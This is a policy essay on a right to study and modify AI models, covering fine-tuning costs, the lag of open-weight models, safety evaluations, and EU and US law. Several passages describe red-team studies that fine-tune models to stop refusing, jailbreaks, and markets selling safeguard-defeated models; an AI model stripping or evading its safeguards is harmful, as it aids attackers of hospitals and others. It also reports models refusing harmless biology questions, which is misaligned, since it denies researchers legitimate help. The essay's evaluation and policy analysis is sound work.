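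| Task | Operations | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 | About $1 |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | About $9 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 58,000 | About $175,000 |
| Train DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 million | About $9 million |
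| Train Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | About $12 million |

These sums cover only one successful run. Failed attempts, staff and data collection would add a great deal to the last three rows. Fine-tuning would still be cheap, since an amateur who needed twenty attempts at the 7-billion-parameter model would spend less than $20 on chips. Most people would also use far less data than ten million tokens, which is roughly 7.5 million words of English.

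Fine-tuning mostly requires the skill and patience to prepare good examples and check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks. Even developers find parts of this difficult. In a survey of 1,411 developers published by Mozilla, 18% named fine-tuning or customising as a challenge of using open models, and 27% named the cost of computing. Only 12% reported no major challenges.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

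The right would be worth less if the models people could modify were much worse than the ones they could rent. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a public hosted model had first matched their scores. The best overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, using a different index, found in May that the gap had averaged four months since January.

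Other tests suggest a larger gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from earlier in 2026, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see. The analysis suggests that developers of open models may be training on the public questions, or at least tuning their models to do well on them. But people who run private tests often use outside hosting firms to protect the questions, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

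Someone who wants help with a letter would barely notice a six-month gap between open and closed models. A household that runs a model on one good graphics card gives up far more performance because of its hardware than because it prefers open weights. Mozilla reports that the best open model trailed the best closed one by only three points on a widely used index. The best model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below.

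### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

Hosted fine-tuning looks like an easier option because the provider supplies the hardware and a strong model, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new models until 6 January 2027 and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

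Users may not be able to use a modified model for long. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that when OpenAI withdrew a batch of older models, it also withdrew their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4.1 from its programming interface on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If so, a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result.

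Other providers still offer fine-tuning. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported that businesses could fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. However, these services are for enterprise customers, not for someone with a ChatGPT subscription.

Some services also let customers fine-tune open-weight models. According to Hugging Face, the AI company Thinking Machines built its service Tinker entirely on such models. If a service lets customers download the result, they can avoid the trap that worried Stallman, because the original weights are already public. This is probably the most promising arrangement for ordinary users, since they need neither a powerful computer nor the original developer's continued goodwill.

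### Users who tried to rebuild GPT-4o

Some people who lost GPT-4o tried to make their own versions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that they were training these versions using the original GPT-4o and OpenAI's programming interface, where the model was still available.

Users can keep talking to the real GPT-4o through a chat program that connects to OpenAI's API, but only for as long as OpenAI keeps the model running. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API on the same day as GPT-4.1. Users who want a permanent substitute would have to fine-tune an open-weight model on replies they had saved from GPT-4o. The computing could cost a dollar or two, and OpenAI could not switch off the new model.

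A copy of GPT-4o built from saved conversations would be a different model with a similar manner. It might answer with the same warmth but respond quite differently to anything the conversations didn't cover. The copy could match GPT-4o's general ability, since gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But users who loved GPT-4o's personality weren't asking for a more capable model.

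Writing a good system prompt would be easier than fine-tuning but may not be enough. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates characters with GPT-4.1 wrote that they had to fine-tune the model because a prompt and a store of reference texts did not produce a consistent personality.

Quiroz-Gutierrez does not report how well the home-made versions worked. The attempts suggest that some people who are not professional programmers also want to modify models, although those who tried were presumably more skilled than most people in the campaign. A hosting firm with GPT-4o's weights could have offered the model to everyone else.

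### What a household, a small firm and a university could do

A household with an ordinary laptop can exercise freedoms 0 and 2 by running a small open-weight model for any purpose its licence allows and giving copies to friends. It can also change the model and share the new version (part of freedom 1, and freedom 3) if someone in the household is willing to learn how. It can study the model by questioning it, but probably can't do much more than that. It needs a hosting firm for the largest models.

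A small firm can do more. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting that chip day and night at $3 an hour would cost about $2,200 a month, and fine-tuning the model on the firm's own letters might cost a small fraction of that. A trillion-parameter model would need at least seven such chips. Renting a server with eight would cost about $17,500 a month, so most small firms would do better to pay a hosting firm for each use. Few would have reason to train a model from scratch.

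A university can exercise all four freedoms over a model whose developer has published everything. It has people who can study the training data, and a research grant could cover the $175,000 needed to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model. Retraining a model like Kimi K2.5 would cost more than such a grant could cover, so the university would have to share the cost with other institutions or borrow a supercomputer from a government, as the Swiss institutions behind Apertus did.

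Most people would benefit from the right mainly through someone else, such as a relative, a hosting firm or a stranger who shares a fine-tuned version. A charter that let people modify models only by themselves and only for private use would do very little for most households. To help them, it would also have to protect those who modify models for others, even though the liability argument is strongest against sharing a modified model with the public.

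## Whether modified models endanger other people

A charter that protects people who modify models for others would protect well-meaning volunteers, but it might also protect people who put third parties at risk. A writer who changes a command in a word processor mostly affects their own documents, whereas someone who changes a capable AI model might end up with a tool for breaking into the computers of a hospital that never agreed to the risk. Further training can weaken the safeguards a developer built into a model, sometimes by accident.

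### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond the harm people can already do with hosted models, search engines and other tools. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds almost none, because many videos already teach it.

The risk added by a right to modify depends on whether it gives people access to models they don't already have. If a charter permits people to modify an open-weight model they have already downloaded, it changes little for criminals with the same file, who would ignore its licence anyway. If the charter instead entitles users to the weights of a hosted model, criminals get a model that they could previously use only under the provider's supervision.

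### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers used to test an open-weight model in the form they released, mainly by checking how often it refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They made versions that almost never refused and had extra training in biology or hacking, and compared these with three other open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models.

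The modified model beat o3 on one of four biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the other three. It generally did better than the other open models. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web search. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The extra training in hacking barely helped. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and without hints none of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, for example, or gave up on promising approaches too soon.

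According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group agreed that even the modified model stayed below the company's "High" threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it, but the study's known weaknesses could bias its estimate of the risk either way. The researchers had limited training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. They also compared their modified model with unmodified rivals, which exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

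Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at marginal risk. If each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release seems acceptable, but after ten releases anyone might be able to download a very dangerous model. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Government tests in 2026

Open models have improved a lot since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them in the summer of 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

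The open models were also much cheaper. A long attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. A criminal who wants to try hundreds of targets might well prefer the cheapest model.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. The test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the two best US models did so six and seven times.

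They also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. On average, the most capable models turned 20 of them into the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. Kimi produced no exploits of this kind.

The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so one success in ten is far from showing that the model could break into a well-run bank. Because the testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, the difference in results still gives a rough idea of what attackers would gain if the US companies published their models' weights.

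These tests reveal less about modification, because the open models hardly needed any. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused in ten exploit-development tasks without such a purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

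A modified GLM-5.2 is therefore probably not much more dangerous as a hacking tool than the original. Biology may be different, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 declined some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than US models did. Someone who removed its refusals would therefore get more help with biology. OpenAI's test supports this, since most of the improvement in biology came from web browsing and from the model no longer refusing. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its built-in safeguards, so how much more help it would give is unknown.

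### How attackers get their models

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. It attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission.

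This evidence gives both sides of the debate over open weights some support. Open models are helping real attackers, so it is hard to argue that the danger is only theoretical. But attackers who lost access to them could turn to the resellers, so the marginal risk of open models is smaller than a count of attacks that used them would suggest. The NCSC's statement does not give the share of attacks that relied on open models or on resellers.

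Better figures will be hard to get. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid monitoring. Still, Anthropic found evidence that AI had let unskilled attackers work at the level of far more capable ones, so hosted models contribute to the problem despite their safeguards. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although a provider can fix such faults in a hosted model after release. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets sell access to models with their safeguards already defeated.

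The attacks are not new, but they have become faster and cheaper. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

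Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who described that attack, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. He says even older open models such as DeepSeek's can become powerful tools when combined with good software, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. This weakens the case for restricting modification, because these attackers don't need a charter or even a modified model. Withholding the next open model would still leave them with the tools they have, though it might keep them from becoming more capable.

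### Safeguards that survive further training

Removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. The models were more than ten times as resistant as those protected by earlier methods that add safeguards after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

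The filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar model without this reduction. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it is given later. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

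Filtering also hinders legitimate users, because a model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses is of little use to a vaccine laboratory. A developer could train a second model for such laboratories, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic. Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open weights safer.

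The method, called GRAM, works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small extra module to the network for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model learns from text on that subject, the training code mostly updates the module and often leaves the rest of the network unchanged.
3. When the model learns from ordinary text, the code occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the model works well with or without it.
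4. After training, the developer can delete a module, and most of the knowledge goes with it.

Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as never training on the subjects, and retraining did not easily restore the knowledge. By contrast, a method that tries to make a finished model forget a subject mostly hid the knowledge, and further training restored nearly all of it.

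With four removable modules, a developer gets sixteen versions of a model from one training run. The developer could publish the weights with all four modules removed and let a vetted laboratory use a version that includes the virology module. People who downloaded the public version could still retrain it to write plainer letters or better Welsh.

GRAM is not ready for this. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot that follows instructions. Removal became more effective as the models grew when compared with ordinary models of the same size, but the larger models still retained more knowledge of the deleted subject than the smaller ones did.

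Deleting modules from a GRAM model to make its weights safe to publish also conflicts with the Free Software Foundation's demand for complete training data. Anyone who received the data would have the texts used to train the deleted modules and could try to train replacements. A developer who used this method would therefore have a good reason to withhold some of the data.

### What defenders gain from access

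Outside testers find faults that developers miss. In October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that, unlike earlier models, an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Within two weeks, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. The fault was in a second line of defence, since the model had refused throughout when all its safeguards were on.

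SecureBio also checks models after release. For its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), it regularly asks them the same 542 biology questions, some dangerous and some harmless. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. The provider might never have told users that its safeguards had been blocking so many harmless questions.

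Neither project required a public release of weights. Some research does require access to the weights, and AISI says this includes part of its own safety work. But a provider can share weights with a government institute without releasing them publicly.

Defenders also need models that will help them, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on it. Biologists have the same complaint. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test with a question about a laboratory method that removes human cells from patients' samples to make microbes easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The expert who wrote the question scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. This was a single question, marked by its own author, but it shows that a cautious provider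 can deny legitimate users useful help.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. They disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face employs people who can set up a large model during an emergency. Most hospitals would have to wait for a supplier to protect them, even if they could download the weights themselves.

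### Attack and defence in computing and biology

In computing, the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw in software can help the software's owner fix it, and the fix takes almost no effort to copy. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploit, although the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks three weeks later.

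Attackers and defenders still don't benefit equally. According to the summary of NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses nothing if an AI agent crashes the target's server, whereas a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the machines that hold its patients' records.

Time matters most in this contest, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Early access to Mythos gave Microsoft a similar head start. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which contained no planted flaw. Both were presumably closed, since AISI has always found closed models ahead. If open models stay four to seven months behind, defenders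 have until about the middle of 2027 to prepare for ones that can do the same, though AISI cautions that the gap could change.

A few months help much less in biology, where, as Amodei pointed out, a defence can take years. His fear that biology favours the attacker is plausible, but it depends on a model being able to guide somebody through most of the steps to making a weapon, and the evidence on that is mixed.

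In a 2025 laboratory study, language models did not noticeably improve novices' results. A common explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from text. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues examined the transcripts and found another reason, that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The 2025 result was therefore partly due to the models' errors, and is weak reassurance about current models.

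Filtering training data is more promising in biology than in computing. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialist knowledge, which a developer can leave out without making the model worse at ordinary work. Hacking depends much more on general ability. OpenAI's modified model failed at it mainly because it managed its time and tools badly, so a model that is excellent at programming and long tasks may become good at hacking even without training on security material. Better defences are probably more useful than filters against hacking.

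### Weak, middling and frontier models

Most of the models people modify at home are small, and anyone who wants to attack a company can get far better ones, so the small models add almost no risk in hacking or biology. Releasing GPT-4o's weights may not add much more. GPT-4o scores below gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and gpt-oss-120b added little to these risks even after OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Open models have improved greatly since then, so GPT-4o's weights would probably add even less now.

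None of these tests covers fraud or fake intimate pictures, and a weak model may be good enough for either. Someone who retrains a small model to imitate a particular person's voice can do real harm with it. But the harm comes from a specific use, and a ban on that use would apply to the offender without stopping the Welsh teacher.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are intermediate cases because they can help with serious attacks, but their weights are already public. Forbidding users to modify them would mostly restrain people who obey the rules, and both models help with hacking even without modification. Sharing a version whose biological refusals have been deliberately removed is harder to defend, since it saves less skilled people the work of removing them. The marginal risk is probably small today and will grow as models give better advice.

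The evidence against publication is strongest for the most capable hosted models. If their weights had been public in July, attackers would have had a model that could build the most serious kind of exploit for about half of the Chrome flaws. The best open model at the time could not build one for any of them. Defenders would also have lost their months of preparation. The case against publication weakens as open models catch up, at least for hacking. In biology, a delay of a few months would achieve little, and a developer would need durable safeguards or good evidence that the model is harmless before publishing its weights.

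Studying a model is much less risky than modifying it, as long as the provider keeps the weights. SecureBio could examine a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards because it was a known organisation working under an agreement, and nobody else received a copy. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model as well as study it. For now, outsiders need supervised access to study the strongest models, but a download would be enough for a model like GPT-4o.

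## What the law already gives and what a charter clause could require

People in the European Union have had a legal right to study software since 1991, and contracts cannot override it. This right is roughly the study half of freedom 1. But legislators had in mind programs that people run on their own machines. It is doubtful that the right covers a model's weights, and even more doubtful that it helps anyone who uses a hosted model.

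### The European right to study a program

The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC*, usually called the Software Directive, protects computer programs by copyright and lists what users may do without the owner's permission. Under Article 5(3), anyone with a right to use a copy of a program may "observe, study or test" how it functions to work out the ideas behind it. They may do this only while loading, running or storing the program in ways they are already entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term that takes this right away.

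The EU's Court of Justice applied the right in 2012. World Programming had bought a learning edition of SAS Institute's statistical software and studied its behaviour to write a compatible rival. The court held that SAS could not use its licence to prevent this kind of study, as long as World Programming did not infringe the copyright, for example by copying the code.

Users have much less freedom to change a program. Article 5(1) allows changes that are necessary to use it for its intended purpose, including error correction, unless specific contract terms forbid them. Confusingly, the directive's preamble adds that a contract may not prohibit error correction. A teacher whose model makes grammatical mistakes in Welsh could argue that retraining it corrects an error, but that argument would be much weaker for someone who wants to give the model a new personality.

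None of this applies to weights unless they are a "computer program", a term the directive does not define. They might be, since the directive covers programs "in any form" and weights determine what a model does much as machine code does for an ordinary program. But a program qualifies only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and nobody writes the weights. They could equally be data that a program, the inference code, reads.

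Users could be worse off if the weights had no protection at all. In a 2015 case about a website that took flight information from Ryanair, the Court of Justice held that the user rights in the EU's database directive don't apply to a database that the directive doesn't protect, so Ryanair was free to restrict use of its database by contract. By the same reasoning, a developer could prohibit people from studying unprotected weights, and Article 8 would not void the prohibition.

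Users of hosted models have an even weaker case, because Article 5(3) applies to people with a right to use a copy of a program. Someone who talks to ChatGPT has a copy of the app, which they may study, but not of the model. The preamble refers more loosely to a right to use a program, and a lawyer might argue from that wording. Even if the argument succeeded, the user could study the model only by sending messages and comparing the replies, which the service already allows.

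### The AI Act and people who modify models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53(2) lifts these two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

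The exemption encourages developers to release models openly but doesn't require it, so it gives users no claim to a model whose developer chooses to keep it closed and do the paperwork. It also excludes models that pose a systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider and takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The guidelines containing this rule are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

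Very few people will reach that threshold, because ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model. Even the new version of Apertus, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens beyond the original 15 trillion, needed only about 13% as much computing as the first training run, so an outside group could have done the same work without becoming a provider.

Modifiers often don't know how much computing the developer used. In that case, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 1/8,000 of the lower threshold.

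These duties are therefore unlikely to affect the teacher with a Welsh model, although the Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, because a group that retrained a model on virology papers could also stay far below the threshold.

### American rules on digital locks

American courts have sometimes treated studying a program as fair use, but they have also enforced contracts that prohibit it, so users there have nothing as secure as Article 5(3). Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also generally prohibits people from breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even on a device they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions.

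In 2024, the Librarian of Congress denied an exemption from section 1201 for research on generative AI. The original petition concerned research on bias, and academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council had asked to extend it to other kinds of untrustworthy behaviour. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) attributes the denial to the office's finding that section 1201 was not the obstacle to this research. The office did not object to the research itself, which it thought was probably lawful under copyright.

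The researchers had described three barriers:

- Providers require an account and may suspend it. Most of the federal trial courts to consider the question have held that using a valid login is not breaking a lock, even if it violates the provider's terms.
- Providers limit how quickly a user can send requests. A researcher who slows down to stay within the limit is complying with it.
- Safeguards block some requests and replies. A jailbreak prompt, worded to get around them, goes through the same processing as any other prompt.

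The company can stop the researchers by removing them from its service, and no exemption from section 1201 would change that. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the office's reasoning because it means that common research methods don't violate section 1201. The law on computer crime is less clear. HackerOne (2025), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, noted that the Justice Department's policy on when to prosecute does not explicitly protect people who test AI for harms unrelated to security. Someone who tests a chatbot for racism may therefore be at more risk than someone looking for a security flaw.

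The decision leaves open whether customers may break the lock on a model that a company puts on their phones. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and the U.S. Copyright Office noted that nobody has conclusively determined whether generative models qualify. Breaking a lock that guarded only the weights might therefore be lawful, but in practice the same lock would probably also guard ordinary software.

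According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office announced on 28 October that it intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions until October 2030. It has grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and will take comments on them until 22 March 2027. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, mentions classes for smart televisions, video games and repair, but none for AI models.

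Gayed also reports that the office plans to renew the exemption for repairing and modifying cars, boats and farm machinery. This is probably the closest American precedent for a right to modify a model. A farmer may alter the software in their own tractor, though the manufacturer doesn't have to help. But the right lapses unless someone petitions for it every three years. The office declined to fast-track only one exemption, which covers the repair of medical devices. Philips and others had opposed it, so hospitals and repair firms have to make their case again.

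Montana passed a Right to Compute Act in 2025, and legislators in other states have proposed similar laws. The Montana act allows the government to restrict people's private use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A student in Montana could use the act to challenge a state law that banned running open-weight models at home. It would not help against a federal ban or a developer's licence, and it does not require companies to supply models.

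### What providers' terms prohibit

In 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibited users from reverse engineering their services, except where the law does not allow such a ban. OpenAI's terms specifically mentioned its models. European users therefore keep whatever rights Article 5(3) gives them, but most other users have agreed not to reverse engineer the services.

OpenAI and Anthropic also prohibited people from using a model's replies to develop competing models. This rule could affect the people who tried to rebuild GPT-4o from saved conversations. A companion that somebody runs at home for personal use hardly competes with OpenAI, but a volunteer who published one for thousands of former GPT-4o users would find that harder to argue. OpenAI could close their accounts without needing to sue anyone.

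Open-weight models don't give the developer this power over accounts, but many have restrictive licences. Standard open-source licences can't limit what people use a work for, so developers who want limits write their own licences. Among the models covered in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 17.8% had customised licences with rules on acceptable use. Whether such licences bind everyone who has the weights depends on copyright.

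### Why copyright may not cover weights

The GPL's conditions depend on copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, nobody needs permission to copy or change them, so the conditions don't apply.

Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that American copyright requires a human author. The case was about a picture made by an AI system, but the reasoning could apply to model weights, since they come from an automated calculation. The paper on model cards concludes that copyright is unlikely to protect weights, though no precedent settles the question.

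A developer could reply that its staff chose the data, designed the network and decided how to train it. These choices shape the weights, but only through billions of small adjustments that nobody makes or predicts individually. The cost of training doesn't help the developer's case, because American copyright protects creative expression, not effort. So the doubt about copyright in the weights seems justified, though a court might still find enough human creativity in a carefully designed training run.

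The developer could rely on a contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a student accepts the terms on a model's download page and later gives a friend a copy. The developer may have a claim against the student, but the friend never agreed to the terms, so their copyleft requirement would not bind the friend.

This uncertainty may give people who want to modify a model for themselves more freedom than the licence suggests, but it hurts those who want modified versions to stay free. A volunteer who released a better Welsh model under copyleft might be unable to stop a company from improving it further and keeping the result private. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the open-source community has not agreed on whether its standard licences can govern weights.

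### Licences that would bind models

*An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French consultancy inno3, proposes a way around part of this problem for free programs with a built-in model, such as a photo organiser that recognises faces. The copyright holder would add a note to the program's existing licence stating that the model counts as part of the program. Anyone who passed the program on under a copyleft licence would then have to supply the weights, training code, settings and either the training data or a description good enough to assemble an equivalent set.

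The duty rests on copyright in the surrounding program, which nobody doubts, not on copyright in the weights. But if someone took the weights out and distributed them alone, the duty would depend on whether copyright covers the weights, which is uncertain. A court could also reject the note's reading of the licence. inno3 concedes this but thinks few companies would want to argue against an interpretation the copyright holder had published in advance.

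The note depends on the claim that weights are like machine code because people can't modify them without the information used to produce them. This is overstated, since fine-tuning usually requires none of the original data. The proposal is more useful for study and thorough retraining. It would not help users of hosted models, because it does not apply when a program only calls a model over the internet.

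*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious licence for open-source code that developers use as training data. A model trained on the code would inherit its copyleft conditions. According to *Хватит халявы* (Antipov, 2026), the developer would have to disclose both the model's architecture and its training data. Unlike the inno3 note, this licence could apply to a company that trained a large chatbot on other people's code.

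Open Source For You's *Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI* reports that the proposed licence is feasible only if AI training is not fair use, but Judge Alsup has already ruled that training on books is fair use. The same weakness frustrated the Free Software Foundation in its dispute with Anthropic. The licence might have better prospects in the EU, where copyright owners can opt their works out of commercial data mining.

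A developer could also leave out any code that carries the licence, or have an AI model rewrite it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) warns that capable AI systems can turn licensed code into an equivalent program free of the original licence's obligations, and that copyleft has no effective defence against this. Licences are therefore unlikely to give AI users much that developers don't want to give. A charter that aims to give users more needs the support of statutory duties.

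### No penalty for modifying one's own copy

No existing charter contains the five clauses that follow, so the wording is only illustrative. The most modest one would protect people who already have a model:

> A person who lawfully holds a copy of a model may study and modify it, or ask someone else to do so. No contract, licence or rule on digital locks may prevent or penalise this.

The clause would bar developers from enforcing contrary terms and require the state to change its law on digital locks. It would extend the European approach from study to modification, and American users would no longer have to petition for exemptions every three years. It would secure freedom 1 as far as the person's copy allows, but would not require the developer to supply source material or training data.

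The words "or ask someone else" matter because most households would need a relative or a hosting firm to do the work. The clause does not give anyone a right to share the modified model with the public. To protect volunteers, a drafter could add a right to publish a LoRA correction, a small file of changes that works only with the original weights. Volunteers could then share their changes without distributing the developer's model. This right would need an exception for corrections that remove safeguards against biological weapons.

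The clause would place no burden on a company that only hosts its models, unless it also put models on its customers' devices. A company that publishes weights would lose some control. The strongest objection is that it might then publish fewer models or lock them more tightly. That risk is real for a developer that would share a model only if nobody altered its safeguards. But people who intend harm would ignore such a condition, and many customers choose open weights because they can adapt them. The Māori broadcaster with its own licence would lose very little, because it could still decide who receives a copy and what they use it for.

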